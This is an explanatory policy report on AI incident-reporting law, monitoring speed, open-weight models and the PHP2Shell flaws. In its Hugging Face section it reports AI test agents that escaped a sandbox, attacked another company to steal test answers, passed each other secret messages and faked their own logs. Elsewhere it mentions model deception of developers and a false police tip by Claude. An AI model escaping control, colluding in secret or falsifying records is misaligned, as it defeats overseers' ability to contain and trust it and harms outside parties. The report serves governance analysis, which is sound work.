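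The American state laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of four events:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real. This means that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
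3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Suppose a medical chatbot's wrong doses kill 100 children in California over a year. The provider would probably not have to report the deaths under SB 53, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it, and 100 separate poisonings are not a single incident. In the EU, the provider could have to report even one death if the chatbot ran on a model covered by Article 55. The state laws are designed for catastrophes and leave out most of the harm that hospitals, poison centres and families see.

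The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of California's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where both developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. The portal doesn't cover ordinary injuries, and the office is required to review only the developers' reports.

### When the clock starts

The event that starts a deadline can matter as much as its length. In California, the 15 days begin when a developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company that spends two months deciding whether an event qualifies could argue that it has not yet discovered one. In New York, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes such a delay harder to defend.

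None of these deadlines limits the time it takes to notice a problem. For example, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected until late September, and that Anthropic notified the police in early October. Most of the 81 days between the tip and the notification therefore passed before Anthropic noticed the problem. A 72-hour deadline could have brought the notification forward by about a week at most, and only better monitoring could have shortened the other two months.

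### What the recipients can do

A report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers since 2 August 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists further measures for companies that fail to report, including warnings, orders and withdrawals.

California's Office of Emergency Services can review an incident report and forward it to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand more evidence, inspect a company or order a fix. A report needs only four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York's office will start by requiring the same four items, but it can write rules that require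 more, including information about what happened after the incident.

The state penalties are small. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in the EU for not reporting, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Both state laws fine only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller developer of a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under these laws for failing to do so.

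California and New York exempt developers' reports from their public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's first is due a year later.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The best test of these laws so far came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access.

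The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-weight models and datasets, to steal the answers to their test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

The main events were as follows:

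- **May:** OpenAI detected irregular activity, but it did not make the problem public.
- **June and July:** The agents gained internet access and attacked Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had breached its systems.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.
- **10 August:** A California official told a legislative hearing that the breach was below the state's reporting threshold.
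- **Late August:** The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Some agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, so investigators also needed evidence that the agents could not alter.

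### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or damage on a huge scale, and the breach caused none of these. Arnold and Llerena examined the fourth kind, deception, one element at a time. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking within a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. A materially higher catastrophic risk was the hardest element to establish,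 since the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

The investigation in late August strengthened the case for a report, because secret messages and faked logs are much better evidence of deception than anything public in July. Snow had spoken about two weeks before the findings came out. The last element, increased catastrophic risk, is still open to argument. An unsupervised cyberattack by an escaped model is the kind of conduct that SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion. The law doesn't specify how much the risk must rise, or compared with what, so officials could reasonably have reached either conclusion.

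The underlying problem is that a developer must answer these questions before it knows whether to report. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce those answers. California's attorney general has since begun investigating the breach. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

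### The dispute over the report to the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta write that the office judged the report insufficient, but that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to file one. The breach did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and it is debatable whether the harm to Hugging Face's property was serious. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

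Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report this breach, but that the Act may not cover similar incidents in future. Some lawyers object more broadly that the Act's exemption for research may put a company's internal tests beyond the law's reach (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the EU could have no legal claim to a report about a model that escapes before release, however much damage it does.

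If the report was voluntary, OpenAI cannot have broken Article 55 by leaving things out of it, and the Commission would have to rely on its other powers, such as requests for information. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Fischer and Presta describe the AI Office's inquiry as an investigation, but the formal stage had apparently not begun by 4 December, when Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

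### The US federal process

No federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, but the White House began to build a reporting process in October 2026. Anthropic had just disclosed several unintended actions by Claude, including 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI) then announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

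The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Under the guidance, companies should test their monitors as well as their agents, preserve evidence, and verify that they can contain an agent before restarting it. In the reporting stage, they should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

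The guidance defines a control incident much more broadly than SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. According to Hoefer, the definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company, so the Hugging Face breach easily fits the definition. A company that follows the voluntary federal guidance would therefore report an event that California officials consider outside their mandatory law.

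The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It does not cover harm from agents that follow instructions, even if they follow them badly, as when a parent asks the medical chatbot for a dose and it gives a dangerous one.

The process is still at an early stage. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The future work it lists includes basic tasks, such as updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users should each do.

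### Near misses and the burden of reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making companies report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A proposal from researchers at Georgetown University, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, goes further and would require reports of all incidents and near misses, however minor.

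The obvious objection is that there would be too many reports. In the invented figures used earlier, the medical chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a day, two of which put a child in hospital. If the provider could find the other 98 and had to report each one, it would file almost 36,000 reports a year. At two hours per report, writing them would take about 40 full-time staff, and the authority would then have to read them.

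Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on how much an authority could learn from an event. If a medical chatbot often gives wrong doses, another case adds little, so a quarterly total would be enough. The first time the chatbot orders a medicine by itself should be reported individually, even if a pharmacist cancels the order. An authority would need the power to revise the list of reportable events by regulation, since events that are new today may soon become routine.

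They would also let companies send a short notice first and the details later. Fischer and Presta describe a case where this would have helped. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and acknowledged it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

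A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever its risk assessments find, but nobody requires it to assess much, the easiest way to comply is to assess less. Matias and Zhang likewise warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting a problem by not checking for it.

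### Independent investigations and shared lessons

METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI set the terms. Mission Local reports that they examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. Their report therefore covers the agents in much more detail than the company's decisions.

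GovAI recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, along with rules on what data developers must preserve. Arnold and Llerena want authorities to have investigative powers because nobody can list in advance everything an investigator will need to know. In the OpenAI case, they still wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had received and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach. None of these details is among the four items in a Californian report.

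An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He has a stake in defending the bill, and an annual audit might have come too late to prevent the breach. But an auditor with a legal right of access would not have needed OpenAI's permission to ask what happened in May.

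Sharing what investigators learn is clearly useful, because a failure at one company often exists at others. After OpenAI's announcement, other developers quickly found similar incidents that they had not noticed or disclosed. A warning in May might have started those searches two months earlier.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to reporting, because a detailed report can contain trade secrets or information that would help attackers repeat the incident. But secrecy can keep information from people who need it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict state officials from sharing companies' assessments of their internal models, since the federal government is usually better placed to handle national security threats. They point out that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under agreements that protect it.

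### Coverage beyond frontier developers

Under American state laws, who must report depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train a model. This exempts small companies, but also small models that can do serious damage. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 experiment in which researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) that adapted its strategy as it spread.

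Matias and Zhang would base the duty to report on how much autonomy a system has, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. They propose collecting reports from every company involved in a deployment, so a clinic would have to report a poisoning linked to its medical chatbot even if the model's developer never learned of it.

These proposals would capture many more downstream results than the current state laws do, but they would also cover thousands of clinics, shops and small software companies. Few of them have staff who could investigate a model. A short form covering what happened, which product was involved and whom to contact would be more realistic than the reports GovAI wants from frontier developers. More reliable ways to identify agents, which GovAI also calls for, would help because a clinic often can't tell whose agent caused a problem.

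### The comparison with aviation

Aviation has long dealt with the same conflict between candour and blame. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding about their approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach those at TWA.

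In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe events to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish them, removes the names, looks for patterns and publishes warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish them, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.

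The 1974 crash strongly supports proposals to collect reports of AI near misses and share them between competitors. Hoefer points out that a candid report about an AI failure would be as useful to a plaintiff as to an engineer, because it may reveal what a company knew and when. To reduce this problem in aviation, US law keeps the safety board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages but lets plaintiffs use the facts it collected. A safe harbour for AI, which GovAI wants governments to test, could similarly protect a company's report while keeping the underlying logs available.

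Current AI laws offer much less protection. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop anyone from using the report's contents as evidence. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records but has no provision for waiving penalties.

The comparison with aviation fails in other respects. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually knows it, whereas a company may not notice for months what its agents have done, and the agents may falsify the record. AI companies are also harder to reward for reporting. One regulator can protect the licence a pilot wants to keep, but an AI company fears lawsuits, lost customers and falling investment, and no regulator can protect it from most of these.

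Anonymity is also harder to preserve. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies train frontier models. If California's annual summary describes two incidents, journalists may quickly guess which companies were involved. Publishing the lessons is riskier too, because a description of how an agent escaped its sandbox could help attackers or other agents, while a warning about a confusing airport approach helps pilots and hardly any criminals.

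Finally, lessons from accidents last longer in aviation than in AI. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a warning can prevent accidents for years, while an AI provider may replace its model before an investigation ends. The longest-lasting lessons for AI will probably concern sandboxes, permissions and monitoring, which companies reuse from one model to the next.

An employee who sees a failure inside an AI company may be the closest equivalent to a pilot who reports a safety problem to NASA. SB 53 already protects some employees who report to the attorney general or a federal authority, but only if the danger is catastrophic or the company has broken the law. A confidential channel for smaller failures would need a recipient that employees do not associate with punishment. NIST could receive these reports, as NASA does in aviation, because it writes standards and does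 not prosecute anyone.

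## Which risks monitoring can contain in time

How much harm a response can prevent depends on how long the response takes and how fast the harm grows. The time has four parts:

**total delay = time to detect + time to trace + time to decide + time to act**

If harm doubles every T days, a total delay of D days multiplies it by 2^(D/T). Suppose the medical chatbot's wrong doses injure one child in the first week, two in the second and four in the third. The company takes 10 days to detect the rise, 21 to trace it to the chatbot, two to decide and two to act, a total of five weeks. In that time the harm grows 32-fold (2⁵), and the wrong doses injure 31 children. If the company restricts answers about doses before tracing the cause, the delay falls to two weeks, the harm grows fourfold (2²), and the wrong doses injure three children.

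Saving a day helps equally at every step, so a company with excellent detectors and a slow committee should focus on speeding up the committee. The time to act also includes the time until the action takes effect, which for a software fix means until people install it.

The same formula gives the longest acceptable delay. If harm doubles every T and a company can tolerate growth by a factor of G, the limit is D = T × log₂(G). For eightfold growth, that is three weeks if harm doubles weekly and three hours if it doubles hourly. Detection gets somewhat faster when harm grows faster, because an alarm set at 20 reports goes off at about 20, however quickly they arrive. Tracing the harm and deciding how to respond do not speed up in the same way. If reports double daily, those 20 become 320 during a four-day investigation.

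Real harms eventually stop doubling, for example when a chatbot has reached most of the people it will reach. The formula's more serious limit is that it multiplies an initial harm, so it is useful only when that harm is small. If the first event kills 10,000 people, even an instant response comes after those deaths, and no series of smaller events has triggered an alarm beforehand.

### Sorting risks by speed and reversibility

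| Example | How fast the harm arrives | Can anyone undo it? | Role of the third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billing assistant overcharges customers | Weeks | Yes, with refunds | Main safeguard |
| An agent pays invoices twice | Minutes to hours | Mostly, if banks recover the money | Main safeguard if software stops the payments automatically, otherwise a supplement |
| Doctors who rely on AI lose the skill of checking doses | Years | Only with long retraining | Supplement |
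| A chatbot recommends dangerous doses | Hours for one child, weeks for a trend | No | Supplement |
| Attackers exploit a newly discovered software flaw | Hours | Partly, since stolen data stays stolen | Supplement |
| Someone uses a model to help release an engineered pathogen | One event may be enough | No | Record |

For the dangerous doses, monitoring can protect later children but cannot help the first one injured, so testing and output filters have to provide most of the protection. Lost medical skills leave plenty of time to respond, but the evidence builds up slowly and has many possible explanations. By the time the figures are clear, a hospital may have nobody left who can teach the skill. A record of a pathogen release could help investigators and might prevent a second release, but it would not protect against the first.

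Safeguards can make a risk containable when monitoring alone would be too slow. Backups make a deleted file recoverable, and a daily spending cap gives a bank time to notice a faulty agent. For many everyday uses of agents, such measures may be cheaper than faster monitoring.

### Open-weight models

The provider of an open-weight model sees little of its use, so it may never detect a harm, and it can never recall existing copies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that small teams can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its parameters. Some developers leave the safeguards out from the start, as Mistral has done with some of its models so that users can test their own moderation.

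A published model can also become more dangerous while its parameters stay the same. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that outscored the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by processing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. An attacker with enough computing power may therefore not need to jailbreak a closed model and risk its provider noticing.

Several things remain visible from outside:

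- **Downloads.** Platforms that host models count them, which gives a rough measure of interest. One download can serve a million people or nobody, and copies passed on elsewhere don't appear in the count.
- **Derived models.** Developers publish altered versions of popular models. A public institute could test the most popular ones every month to see whether they still refuse dangerous requests.
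- **New techniques.** Goemans and colleagues suggest watching GitHub, social media, research papers and the leaderboards of agent benchmarks for methods that make existing models more capable.
- **Cloud computing.** Large models need powerful computers, which many users rent. A cloud company could check customers' identities, look for unusual patterns of computation, or keep logs only when a precise classifier detects something like pathogen development.
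- **Attacks.** Firewalls, decoy servers and breach investigations record an attack whichever model the attacker used. They seldom show which model that was, or whether there was one.

The cloud measures are the least certain. Goemans and colleagues think they work best in combination, so that a spike in computation together with a content flag could justify inspecting a few logs. They doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable, and critics object that identity checks on cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. These measures also do not cover models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

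None of these sources gives the provider a way to stop an attack. Only the possible victims and the people who maintain their software can act.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2026, audits with AI models showed that attackers could exploit two old flaws in it to run their own code on a server without logging in. In one of them, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment could leave half-finished data, which PHP later treated as valid. Researchers named the pair PHP2Shell, and *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10.

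The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the discovery and the leak. News reports supply most of the later events:

- **2024:** While fixing another problem from a security audit, a PHP developer found the first signs of the memory flaw. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it.
- **30 July 2026:** The security firm Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme.
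- **11 August:** A Calif researcher reported a way to take over servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day.
- **17 October:** Amazon's decoy servers recorded the earliest known attempt to attack.
- **20 October, about 15:00 UTC:** The flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, two days before the planned release of the fixes.
- **21 October, 13:40 UTC:** PHP's security team released the fixes early.
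- **29 and 30 October:** Security companies reported successful break-ins.
- **19 November:** PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) gives the release time, which puts the fixes less than 23 hours after the leak. The team could move that fast because it had already spent 71 days on the problem since the August report. Before that, it had lost much more time deciding on a fix. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's extensions, and the security team worked by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this delay a structural failure.

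Attack attempts then grew faster than any organisation could have written a fix. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports counts from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare logged thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands by 45 minutes after it, and roughly ten times that number by two hours after it. Over those last 75 minutes, the count doubled about every 23 minutes.

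Most of these attempts did no known harm. By 22 October, the security company Defiant had blocked more than 74,000 exploit and probing attempts and had confirmed no break-ins at the more than five million WordPress sites it protects. A week later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that one security company had seen at least six successful attacks. Another described a suspected Chinese campaign that breached servers affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a breach at a European government body, with signs that the attackers used AI agents. The true number of victims is probably higher, because spies try to stay hidden. The known harm fell on a few valuable targets, and the mass attack many had feared did not happen.

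Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says coordinated disclosure did much to limit the damage. The largest web hosts received fixes before the public did, and the flaws stayed largely secret in the meantime. Whittaker also credits luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said he had expected attackers to move much faster, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The difficulty probably stopped casual attackers more than skilled ones, because a team at one security startup built a working attack in less than a day. Firewalls also blocked many attempts, and some Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, which protected them but disrupted service.

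Nobody has separated these effects, so the case cannot show how much the early fixes achieved. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. Few break-ins would be consistent with either a successful response or an exaggerated threat. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare hosts that received the fixes early with similar hosts that did not.

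The last step, in which operators applied the fix, was the slowest. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the first day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. More than 22.6 million exposed installations were still potentially affected on 30 October, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026). Amazon argues that companies should now set deadlines for such repairs in hours, because the usual limits of seven or 30 days assume slower attackers.

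### Is monitoring too late for extreme risks?

The case for precaution is that monitoring downstream results means learning from harm, and a single occurrence of some harms would leave nobody able to use the lesson. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares AI with fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, whose institutions built trust and working procedures over decades. With AI, potential harms are growing more severe while the time to respond shrinks, which makes learning by doing undesirable or impossible. Mengesha wants far more investment in crisis response, but accepts that prevention still has the higher expected value where human survival is at stake.

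Monitoring could increase harm by giving companies an excuse to release a model too soon. Suppose monitoring prevents 60% of the harm from a model, but the promise to monitor leads a company to release a model that is three times as dangerous. Expected harm is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 times what it would have been with the safer model and no monitoring.

This second argument is hard to test because nobody can observe when a company would otherwise have released its model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update fits it only loosely, because the company blames its trust in favourable test results, not its confidence in monitoring. Mengesha points to another way flexible commitments can weaken. Anthropic has proposed that a developer could lower its safeguards if a competitor passes the same capability threshold without them.

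Defenders of monitoring reply that prevention fails too. If each release of a powerful model had an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 100 releases would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Mengesha concludes that once prevention has received most of the attention, a society may do more good by spending its next dollar on its ability to respond. This argument supports adding a third stage, but not releasing a model whose first failure could be catastrophic.

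In a staged release, a provider starts with a small group and watches the results before letting in more people, so fewer people are exposed to a harm before it is first noticed. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this approach because it gives society time to prepare and lets researchers study real use on a small scale. The rule of three shows how much each stage can rule out. After 100,000 uses without a serious injury, the rate could still be 3 in 100,000, so the next million uses could bring 30 injuries. Each stage also has to last longer than the harm takes to appear and reach the provider. Two weeks may be enough to detect wrong doses, but dependency on a chatbot develops over months.

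For extreme misuse, the choice of early users matters more than their number, since one attacker is enough to cause the harm. A provider can admit vetted defenders first, such as the people who maintain important software. PHP's disclosure worked similarly, with the largest hosts getting the fixes first. However, staging depends on the provider keeping control of the model. Meta first gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and someone leaked it online within a week. A company that publishes a model's parameters has no later stage to cancel, so the argument for precaution is strongest for those releases.

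Another reply is that near misses, such as the Hugging Face breach, can give warning before the first catastrophe. That breach led other developers to find similar incidents of their own. But someone has to act on the warning, and early signs of a flaw in PHP in 2024 did not make its repair a top priority until a working attack appeared two years later. Some catastrophes may also have no near misses, for instance if a careful group plans a single attack with an open-weight model on its own computers.

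OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update and the response to the PHP flaws show that people can contain some fast-moving problems within days. The harm in both cases was limited or partly reversible, so neither tests the claim about extreme risks. The case for precaution instead rests mostly on arithmetic and on comparisons with other dangerous technologies. Requiring a record of AI catastrophes before accepting that case would defeat the purpose of precaution, which is to prevent them.

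### The adaptation cycle

Because societal adaptation takes a model's spread as given, it works for open-weight models too. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as a cycle of three steps:

1. **Identify, forecast and assess the risks.** Analysts trace a path from an AI system to a particular harm. They use information from before the model's development, from tests, from its use and from incidents.
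2. **Identify and evaluate possible responses.** Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage afterwards. Against fake emails that trick staff into revealing secrets, a company could hide employees' contact details (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails (defence) and plant misleading documents on its servers (remedy). Evaluation covers cost and the effect on beneficial uses.
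3. **Implement the responses and measure whether they work.** The results feed into the next assessment.

Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to carry out this cycle its resilience. The PHP case went through the cycle more than once. In 2024, developers found the memory flaw but underestimated it. AI-assisted audits corrected the assessment in August 2026. The security team chose among competing fixes and released one in October, then had to correct it in November. At least one weakness in the first response was discovered only after its release, which illustrates why the third step includes measurement.

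The main doubt about adaptation is whether it can happen fast enough. Speed limits and safety campaigns have helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, and fewer people smoke, but action on smoking took decades after its dangers were widely known. Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. They also warn that some damage, such as political instability after sudden mass unemployment, may become permanent if nobody interrupts it early. Their paper gives a framework with examples but does not measure how much harm any of the proposed measures would prevent.

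Planning ahead could shorten the decision step. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file "if-then" plans for particular scenarios. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation will do and which resources it has set aside. An organisation could lose a financial bond if it failed to act when its trigger was met. A plan for a flaw in common web software, for example, might list who runs the software and who can switch services off.

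The evidence for such a register is indirect. In experiments modelled on climate change, groups that did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay failed to cooperate, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. Mengesha argues that AI companies and governments would be more willing to bear their share of the costs if they could see each other's plans. No test has shown that the register would have this effect. Companies also have reasons to resist it, because a published trigger limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors.

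Money is a more immediate obstacle. Making society more resilient benefits everyone, but whoever does the work pays for it, so organisations tend to leave it to others. The PHP Foundation says that AI-assisted research has increased the number of reports its security team receives, and that the team has worked through more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible ones since July. Whittaker notes that the number of contributors has stayed about the same while large technology companies fail to pay for their share of the software's use. When the emergency fixes came out in October, a volunteer prepared installable packages.
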